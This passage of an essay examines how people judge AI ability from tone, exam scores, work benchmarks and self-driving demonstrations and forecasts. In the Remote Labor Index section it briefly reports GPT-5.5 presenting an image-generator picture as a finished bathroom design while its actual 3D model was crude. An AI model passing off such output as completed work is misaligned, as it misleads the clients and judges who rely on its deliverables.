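More recent experiments suggest limits to what presentation can do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were equally confident in their decisions whichever kind of explanation they saw, or if they saw none. Their confidence fell when the AI was less certain, but only from about 5.9 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. These results differ from the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, perhaps because people were rating their own decisions instead of the AI's answers.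 *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested a warm tone and replies tailored to the user. In every group, between 38 and 44 percent of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed it. A friendly manner may therefore matter less than sounding knowledgeable.

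Outside the laboratory, people see many cues at once. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when the sources give the answer little support. Researchers can't tell from records of real conversations how much each cue matters, because the records show what users typed next, not what they believed or did.

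### Making tone informative

One reply to these findings is that people are right to pay attention to tone, and that developers should make it a reliable guide to accuracy. If a model said "I'm sure" only when it was very likely to be right, it would be reasonable to trust its confident answers. The experiments give this reply some support, because people respond strongly to expressions of doubt and the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had useful information about their own errors.

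Ordinary answers made little use of that information. Earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite found that models rarely expressed confidence or doubt unless asked to, and that people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" even more than on emphatic ones. People may therefore trust a model that never hedges more than one that says it is certain.

Even a model whose words matched its internal confidence perfectly would sometimes mislead people. In about a quarter of the pairs that Steyvers and colleagues compared, the models were at least as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one, so wording that matched their confidence would have made the wrong answer sound at least as certain. These results are for models released by 2024. Newer models may be better at detecting their errors or expressing uncertainty, but users can't infer either from how the models write.

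## Exam scores compared with performance in professional work

An exam seems a safer basis for judgment than a persuasive explanation, because examiners compare each answer with a known solution. OpenAI heavily emphasized exam results when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and the most famous was its score on the US bar exam. How much a good score indicates about professional work depends on why such exams are useful for judging people.

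### What a licensing exam leaves out

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the wider ability that people take it to measure. American states use bar exams to decide who is fit to practice law, but candidates don't have to interview an upset client, notice that a document is missing or advise someone against suing. The examiners can leave these skills out because nearly all candidates have been to law school and have spent their lives dealing with other people. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has usually learned many of these skills too.

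No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a test score is meaningless in itself and that only the inferences people can draw from it matter. A language model hasn't been to law school or worked in an office, so anyone who infers from its exam score that it can do legal work has to show that exam scores and skill at legal work go together in models, for example by checking whether models with higher scores also draft better contracts.

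### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers." This was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple-choice questions and half written work. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated this. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that the claim had led to much speculation about the future of lawyers.

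GPT-4's reported exam result suggests a threat to lawyers' jobs only if GPT-4 really outranked nine in ten candidates and rank on the exam carries over to legal work. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, mainly disputed the ranking. OpenAI had cited no source for it, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. An unofficial chart from a similar exam held in Illinois in February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, close to GPT-4's 298. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and people who retake it score much lower than first-timers.

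The table gives the percentage of people in each group who scored below GPT-4, according to Martínez.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90% | 95% | 69% |
| July candidates | 68% | 86% | 48% |
| First-time July candidates | 62% | 79% | 42% |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45% | 69% | 15% |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. His figures imply that about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common passing mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outscored 32 of the 70 who passed, or a little over 45 percent. (His abstract gives 48 percent.) He got the same multiple-choice score when he repeated that part of the exam. The last column is the least certain because he found that the original researchers had not followed the official procedure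 for grading the written answers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

Changing the comparison group does not change GPT-4's reported score, which was 28 points above the usual passing mark. Even the bottom row places it near the middle of the people who had just qualified. If the exam measured the same thing in a model as in a person, the corrected figures would still describe a fairly ordinary new lawyer, but whether it does is the larger question.

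### From the exam to legal work

Martínez gives reasons to doubt that the bar exam is a good measure of lawyers at all. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's tasks. He adds that because GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text, it in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open. This makes the comparison with human candidates unfair, but it matters less for legal work, since practicing lawyers can look things up too.

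Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of the exam questions OpenAI used had been in GPT-4's training data. They were more concerned that language models don't solve problems as people do. According to VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4*, they argued that models acquire and use knowledge so differently from people that a human exam can lead to wrong conclusions. A model that does well on an exam may also have the skills the exam doesn't test, but its score doesn't support that inference as a person's would.

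AI models can lack a skill that no examiner would think to test, such as citing only real court cases. Anyone who knows enough law to pass the exam also knows that a case has to exist before it can be cited. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers filed the brief about two weeks before GPT-4 came out, so the incident does not show how a model with a passing score would have done. Judges have found many more invented citations since then, but these cases can't provide an error rate because nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

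APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, is closer to a lawyer's daily work. Its 480 tasks cover corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, and each takes an expert about two hours. In one, the AI has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. It receives a folder with the relevant documents, along with files about another client and privacy laws from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30 percent (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

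This is much less impressive than a high rank on the bar exam, but the 30 percent figure covers all three professions and does not measure how much of a lawyer's work the model could do. Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so they may be harder than typical work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the models would have done better with simpler tools than the 79 the test gave them.

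### Patients who ask a chatbot

Models can also pass medical licensing exams. In a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested whether this knowledge helps patients. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants used one of three chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

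When the researchers typed the full scenarios into the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and recommended the right action 56.3 percent of the time, according to *Study* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and was more likely to name the right condition, according to *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by a family doctor who co-wrote the study.

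Naming a condition from a complete written case is much like answering an exam question, and accuracy on that task fell by about 60 percentage points once a person was involved. Choosing an action is more useful to a patient, but the chatbots got barely more than half of those choices right even with all the facts, so much of the shortfall on that task was present before a person was involved.

About half the mistakes in the conversations seemed to come from the users, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. With those details, it would probably have suggested gallstones, the correct answer. In other conversations the chatbot named the right condition, but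 the participant didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the end. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good advice with bad and users had trouble telling them apart, as expected from the experiments on confident answers.

In the most quoted example, two participants had the same scenario, a brain hemorrhage. Both described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache. The chatbot sent the one who called it the "worst headache ever" to hospital and told the one who called it "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. Bean takes this as proof that very small changes in wording matter. They can, but chatbot answers also vary by chance, and one conversation of each kind can't show which caused the difference.

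An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a doctor has to get them from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter. Blaming the users would overlook this skill, which the exam didn't test. Medical schools teach it, so people can reasonably expect it of anyone with a medical license. Bean thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions too. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models do so about six times as often as the version in the study.

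OpenAI also said that its newer models are much better at health questions in general, but it relied on internal data. The family doctor who helped run the study writes that tests of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The study also used invented scenarios, and Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, points out that people may talk differently about their own health. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone with a real headache consults a chatbot in late 2026. They are much better evidence that a model's score on complete written cases can greatly overstate how much an ordinary user will get out of it.

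Some wrong answers also do far more harm than others. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a paper on a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, notes that telling a patient with an emergency to wait can be fatal, while sending someone with a mild condition to hospital mainly uses up medical resources.

### Doctors who use AI

The evidence on doctors is more favorable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomized trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their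 own. Doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials.

The AI alone was again working from a written case, in which someone had already collected and selected the facts. A trial of this kind compares doctors and AI only on the part of a doctor's work that resembles an exam. It cannot show how the AI would do with a patient who forgets to mention where the pain is, so these results don't establish that the doctor is no longer needed.

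Doctors may have gained more than the public because they know which facts to give the AI and can recognize a poor answer. No trial described above tested this explanation directly, and the trials also differed in their models and tasks. Medical training does not fully protect doctors from bad AI advice. In another randomized study that *AI Consilium* describes, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

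### Tests built from paid work

A more direct way to test whether AI can do people's work is to give it tasks from their jobs. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, that experts devised to represent 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a redesign of an engagement ring. In both tests, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. The table below, which draws on Brand and Burnham, shows the share of tasks on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The exception is APEX-Agents, where an AI grader checks answers against a list of required facts.

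| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Law, banking, consulting | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what is needed | Much that is irrelevant | Only what is needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

A reader could conclude from the first column alone that AI was ready to take over most office work, or from the last alone that it was nearly useless. The difference doesn't come from testing better models on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both of the other tests, and its results on a separate version of GDPval suggested that it would have scored above 74 percent on this one.

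The length of the work doesn't explain the difference either, since the two-hour tasks were harder for AI than the seven-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. They could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

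The type of work probably matters more. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index needs video, drawings and 3D models. Many professionals make these with programs such as Photoshop, which did not run on the Linux computers the AI used, so it had to use less capable substitutes. The GDPval tasks also come with everything the AI needs, and the AI doesn't have to ask a client what they meant or deal with the clutter of a real office. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions make it easier than real freelance work, where the client's description may leave things out. This explanation is less certain, because the Remote Labor Index team also checked that its projects contained all the necessary information.

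When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best score was 2.5 percent, or six of its 240 projects. By July 2026, less than a year later, the best score was Claude Fable 5's 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 was second at 8.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 was third at 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, but that figure covers only the 218 projects that researchers had scored before the US government restricted access to the model.

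Some of this rise may be due to better elicitation. At first the models had an hour for each project and little useful software. In the latest round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized drafts and sent them back for revision. Earlier, when the researchers had improved only the time limit and the software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4 percent.

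Some of the failures could still fool a client. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening the file. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of the human ones, the AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

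Even tests made from paid work leave out parts of a job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excluded projects that required direct contact with clients, physical labor or a long wait for results. A tutor or a wedding photographer would learn very little from an exam score or an RLI score. Because of these gaps, Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to mean that people will hand over more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI can replace them in whole jobs.

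### What exam scores got right

Despite the many reasons to distrust exam scores, GPT-4's bar exam result did reflect a large improvement. Martínez estimates that the earlier GPT-3.5 scored higher than only about 2 percent of first-time candidates, while GPT-4 scored higher than 62 percent. He calls this "clearly an impressive leap," even though his estimate puts GPT-4 well below the 90th percentile. Such improvements are a reason not to ignore exam scores altogether, as Narayanan and Kapoor came close to doing when they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots."

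The jump in exam scores correctly indicated that later models would get better at professional work. Someone who attributed it to memorized answers would have had no reason to expect much improvement. GPT-4o scored 13.7 percent on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in OpenAI's original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 47 percent, and a few months later the top score was 74 percent. Scores on the Remote Labor Index started far lower but also rose with newer models.

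Exam scores were a poor guide to the size of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam, 40 on the law school admission test, and none on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. An employer could have expected a huge improvement in writing or none at all, depending on whether they looked only at the bar exam or only at the GRE.

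The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but it greatly overestimated how much work the newest models could do. A buyer can use scores like these to choose which of two models to try first, but still has to test that model on the actual work.

Exam-style results can also help to find the cause of a failure. In the Oxford study, the chatbots' users did badly, but the models named the condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full scenarios. The models therefore had most of the medical knowledge needed for that task and had to get better at finding out what was wrong with the person asking. Without the 94.9 percent score, the users' poor results might have suggested that the models needed to learn more medicine.

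## The record of self-driving demonstrations and forecasts

The work tests in the last section are only a few years old, so it is too early to know how well most conclusions from them will hold up. Self-driving cars have a much longer record. Engineers sent them across whole countries in 1995. People impressed by such drives have often named a date by which the technology would be ready, and most of those dates have passed.

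### The long drives of 1995

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode across the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2 percent), as Crowe and Jochem (2015) report in *Back to the Future*. A program found the lane from video of the road's markings, edges and ruts. The researchers had to steer on newly paved roads without markings, and sometimes in low sun or shadow. They also worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, though Franke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2013) say in *Making Bertha See* that a radar-based cruise control managed the speed.

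That November, a German team under Ernst Dickmanns took a car about 1,600 kilometers from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The car controlled its own steering and speed for about 95 percent of the way and reached 180 kilometers an hour on an open stretch of autobahn. It made more than 400 lane changes, but Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* explains that the safety driver triggered them, because the car wasn't monitoring the road behind it. At top speed the safety driver also had to look out for distant obstacles. In a 1997 paper, Dickmanns wrote that the car could not handle roadworks with yellow lines on top of the white ones, because it saw only in black and white, and that it was too late in detecting cars that cut in.

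Both teams were optimistic. Dickmanns expected computers would soon be powerful enough for "rather complex" real-world problems, a forecast too vague to check. Pomerleau recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that his team had thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. After 20 years, nobody could buy or hire a fully autonomous car. Pomerleau said then that the technology was probably another five or ten years off, and that the first prediction "wasn't that far off." Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Pomerleau's second forecast was about right if a taxi service in part of one metropolitan area counts as fully autonomous driving.

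A figure like 95 percent understates how much work is left. Franke and colleagues report that the driver of the German car had to intervene every 9 kilometers on average. Americans, by comparison, drive more than 500,000 miles for each reported crash. If every intervention had prevented a crash, the car would have had to go about 94,000 times farther between interventions to match American drivers. Most of the interventions surely prevented nothing so serious, but the gap was still enormous. Such percentages also hide progress. In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi did 99 percent of its own driving from San Francisco to New York. That is barely above the minivan's 98.2 percent, but the Delphi car controlled its own speed and the minivan apparently didn't.

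### The DARPA races and Google's first cars

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. None finished, and the best of them got 7.4 miles along a 142-mile course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, which showed that it would have been wrong to conclude from the first race that the technology was hopeless. Six of the eleven finalists finished DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007, which added intersections, parking and traffic but took place on a closed air base with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

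General Motors sponsored Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. In January 2008, the company told the Associated Press that it planned to test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road by 2018. By 2018 it was selling a Cadillac that steered itself on mapped highways while the driver watched the road. Its test cars in San Francisco had people at the wheel.

Google, building on the experience of the Urban Challenge, announced in August 2012 that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, always with a trained person ready to take over. The next month its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Five years later, invited families in Phoenix were riding in Waymo's vans, usually with an employee in the driver's seat. Brin's forecast was right if those rides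 count as experiencing a self-driving car, and otherwise about three years too early.

### Company forecasts from 2016 on

The boldest forecasts came after carmakers and ride-hailing companies joined in.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position when it fell due |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing service in 2021 | None in service; Ford's partner Argo AI closed the next year |
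| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without "a single touch" | No such drive |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis" on the road in 2020 | No Tesla robotaxi service |
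| Musk, 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin with safety monitors on board |

In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports the last of these failures and notes that Tesla also ran a limited service around San Francisco with human drivers. Musk described the coast-to-coast drive as a goal, so he committed to it less firmly than to the million robotaxis.

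These forecasters were all selling cars, rides or shares, so they had reasons to sound confident whatever their engineers thought. The table can't show how many of them sincerely overestimated the technology after a good demonstration. It is better evidence about the people who believed them, since few outsiders had any evidence except the companies' announcements and some impressive drives.

### Why a flawless drive says little about safety

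Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car will almost always get through a demonstration without one. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

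If every mile carries the same independent risk, a fleet with this rate will complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, n has to be large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and when F is this small, the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. The required distance is therefore about 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

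This mileage is the minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a human-level death rate to within 20 percent. Comparisons based on less serious events require much less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

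A single drive is far too short to show that a car is safe. A car that killed people at a hundred times the human rate would still complete a 100-mile trip without a death 99.99 percent of the time. Even Google's 300,000 miles without an accident were weak evidence of safety. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would have had about a 57 percent chance of the same record, and Google's cars had a trained person ready to take over.

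The AI pioneer John McCarthy had made a similar estimate in *Computer Controlled Cars*. He thought it would take about 25,000 "automobile years" to show that a system was five times safer than a human driver. At 10,000 to 12,000 miles a year, that is 250 to 300 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. That may matter for some of RAND's larger estimates, such as 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement, but Kalra and Paddock didn't use the bell curve to calculate the 275 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system safety mailing list, makes a better objection. It points out that no company would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that researchers should ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Counting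 the earlier evidence could reduce the number of miles an engineer or regulator needs, but it doesn't help someone watching a video of a drive, who hasn't seen that evidence.

The author also agrees that the assumption of constant conditions is usually wrong. A company may change the software or move the cars to a snowier city, which makes the earlier miles weaker evidence of how the cars will perform.

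### Rare situations, chosen routes and hidden help

Rare situations also help to explain why progress seems to slow after a good demonstration. Suppose there are a thousand situations a car can't handle, such as a mattress on the highway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. The car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, so it has a 99 percent chance of avoiding them all on a 100-mile drive. After engineers have fixed the first hundred, it will still meet one about every 11,000 miles. To reduce that to one every million miles, they have to fix 990 of the original thousand.

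A company can avoid many such situations by choosing the route. In August 2013, a Mercedes drove itself about 100 kilometers from Mannheim to Pforzheim, through narrow villages and many roundabouts, to show that autonomous driving was no longer limited to highways. It was a real achievement, but Franke and colleagues, who worked on the car, explain that they had a detailed map of the route, with lane lines and curbs marked by hand, and had calculated the best driving paths in advance. They wrote that lane recognition in cities "remains an unsolved problem," and one of their aims was to find out which situations still caused trouble. But a viewer who saw only the drive might have assumed that the car could do the same in any town.

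Tesla was much less open. In a video released in October 2016, it said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In testimony that Reuters reported in 2023, a Tesla engineer said that the car had followed a route the team mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over in practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could already use. As with any selected demonstration, viewers couldn't tell how many worse attempts came before it.

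People can also help from a distance. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator drove a robotaxi up a curb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Remote workers at other companies typically advise the driving software instead of steering the car. Neither kind of help makes a service fraudulent, but an observer who doesn't know about it will credit the software with some of what people did, and would have blamed it for the human mistakes in the two Austin crashes.

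### What the Uber and Cruise crashes showed

A crash can make people too pessimistic about self-driving cars. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. In a survey by the motoring organization AAA the following month, 73 percent of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 percent in late 2017. People can have that fear and still think the technology can work. The error is to treat a death like Herzberg's as proof that no company will ever build a safe driverless car.

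The death was fairly strong evidence against the safety of Uber's own cars. They had driven roughly 3 million miles, and human drivers would have only about a 3 percent chance of causing a death over that distance. A few million miles without a death would have been almost no evidence about safety. The death was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which used different software and procedures.

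The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This made the crash more informative than a count of one death, since the same flaw could have endangered anyone who crossed a road in the same way. But the flaw was in one design, and engineers could correct it.

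The Board also found that the safety operator had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash. Uber had not properly assessed the risks or supervised its operators. The Board reached these findings by investigating how the company worked, so they would have been just as damning if Herzberg had survived. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue, which was sensible because the evidence was about one company.

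The car's behavior mattered even more in the Cruise case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Many human drivers would also have hit her, but few would have driven on, because they would have suspected she was under the car.

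Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials accused Cruise of not showing them the video of the dragging at first, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

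A regulator is right to suspend a company that hides what its cars did, since it can't judge their safety without honest reports. That reason applies however good the technology is. Waymo kept operating on the same San Francisco streets and later expanded in the city, so Cruise's collapse didn't prove that driverless taxis couldn't cope with a city.

### Waymo, Tesla and others in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American rivals. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year (WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026)). By September it served 14 cities with more than 4,000 vehicles (RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026)). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in Los Angeles,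 Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026)).

The company said in February that it had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously (SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026)), which is short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about two deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95 percent confidence. The record also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Nobody would blame Waymo's software for that death, but a count of all deaths in crashes involving its cars would include it.

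Injuries are more useful to compare because there are more of them. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They calculated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo helped produce both results, but it has to report its crashes to the government, which makes it harder to leave any out.

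Waymo's cars still make mistakes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that the company recalled more than 1,200 of them in 2025 because they were hitting chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026, one struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries.

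Tesla has expanded its ride service more slowly than it promised. It planned to expand to Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of 2026. In September, RTTNews named all of these except Phoenix and Las Vegas among the cities where Tesla offered driverless rides. Amazon's Zoox was still testing in a few cities in February, and Baidu runs driverless taxis in several cities in China.

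Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet with the same injury rate as human drivers would be expected to cause about 2.4 reported injuries over that distance, and would have a 9 percent chance of causing none. Tesla's mileage figure also excludes miles with a safety monitor on board. Tesla mostly keeps its driverless cars on slow streets, while the human rate includes every kind of road.

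The most widely quoted comparison makes Tesla look much worse than human drivers. The news site Electrek counted nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Nine crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000.

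The larger problem is that Tesla has to report bumps that few people would report. In the 43 robotaxi crashes on file by November 2026, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). In several cases another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Electrek's figures are a reason to doubt that Tesla's early cars were safer than human drivers, especially as the cars had safety monitors on board, but the figures can't show that the cars had comparable crashes several times as often as human drivers.

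### Wrong in kind or only in date

People who forecast that cars would one day carry the public without a driver were right, though their dates were usually too early. Carnegie Mellon's 1995 forecast was at least five years too early, as was Musk's promise of a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. People who concluded from the 2004 race or the death in Tempe that it would never happen were wrong about the outcome, not just the timing.

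Several forecasts were also wrong about the kind of service that would arrive. General Motors in 2008 and Musk in 2019 expected ordinary owners to soon have cars that could drive themselves almost anywhere. The companies that succeeded instead run taxis in areas they have chosen and prepared, with staff to help when a car gets stuck. Waymo's fleet in September 2026 was less than half a percent of the million cars Musk had forecast. A good drive on one route was decent evidence that engineers could make cars work on other routes with enough effort, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that the car could already drive those routes or that the effort would be small.

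Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, made more accurate forecasts than most. In 2015 he said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's license four and a half years later, which was far too optimistic for almost every family in the country. But in 2016 he told an audience in Austin that estimates of three years and thirty years were both partly right, because the cars would come first to places with easy roads and good weather. Waymo began giving driverless rides to invited passengers in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix three years later, in 2019, but the thirty-year estimate can't be fully judged until 2046.

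## Expert predictions checked against outcomes

Most people who predicted when self-driving cars would arrive had a commercial interest in them. Scientists and scholars with less at stake have also inferred too much from a few performances, sometimes overestimating AI and sometimes underestimating it.

### Watson and cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer when its best candidate scored high enough. The same week, IBM announced that it would adapt the technology for medicine and expected the first products within two years.

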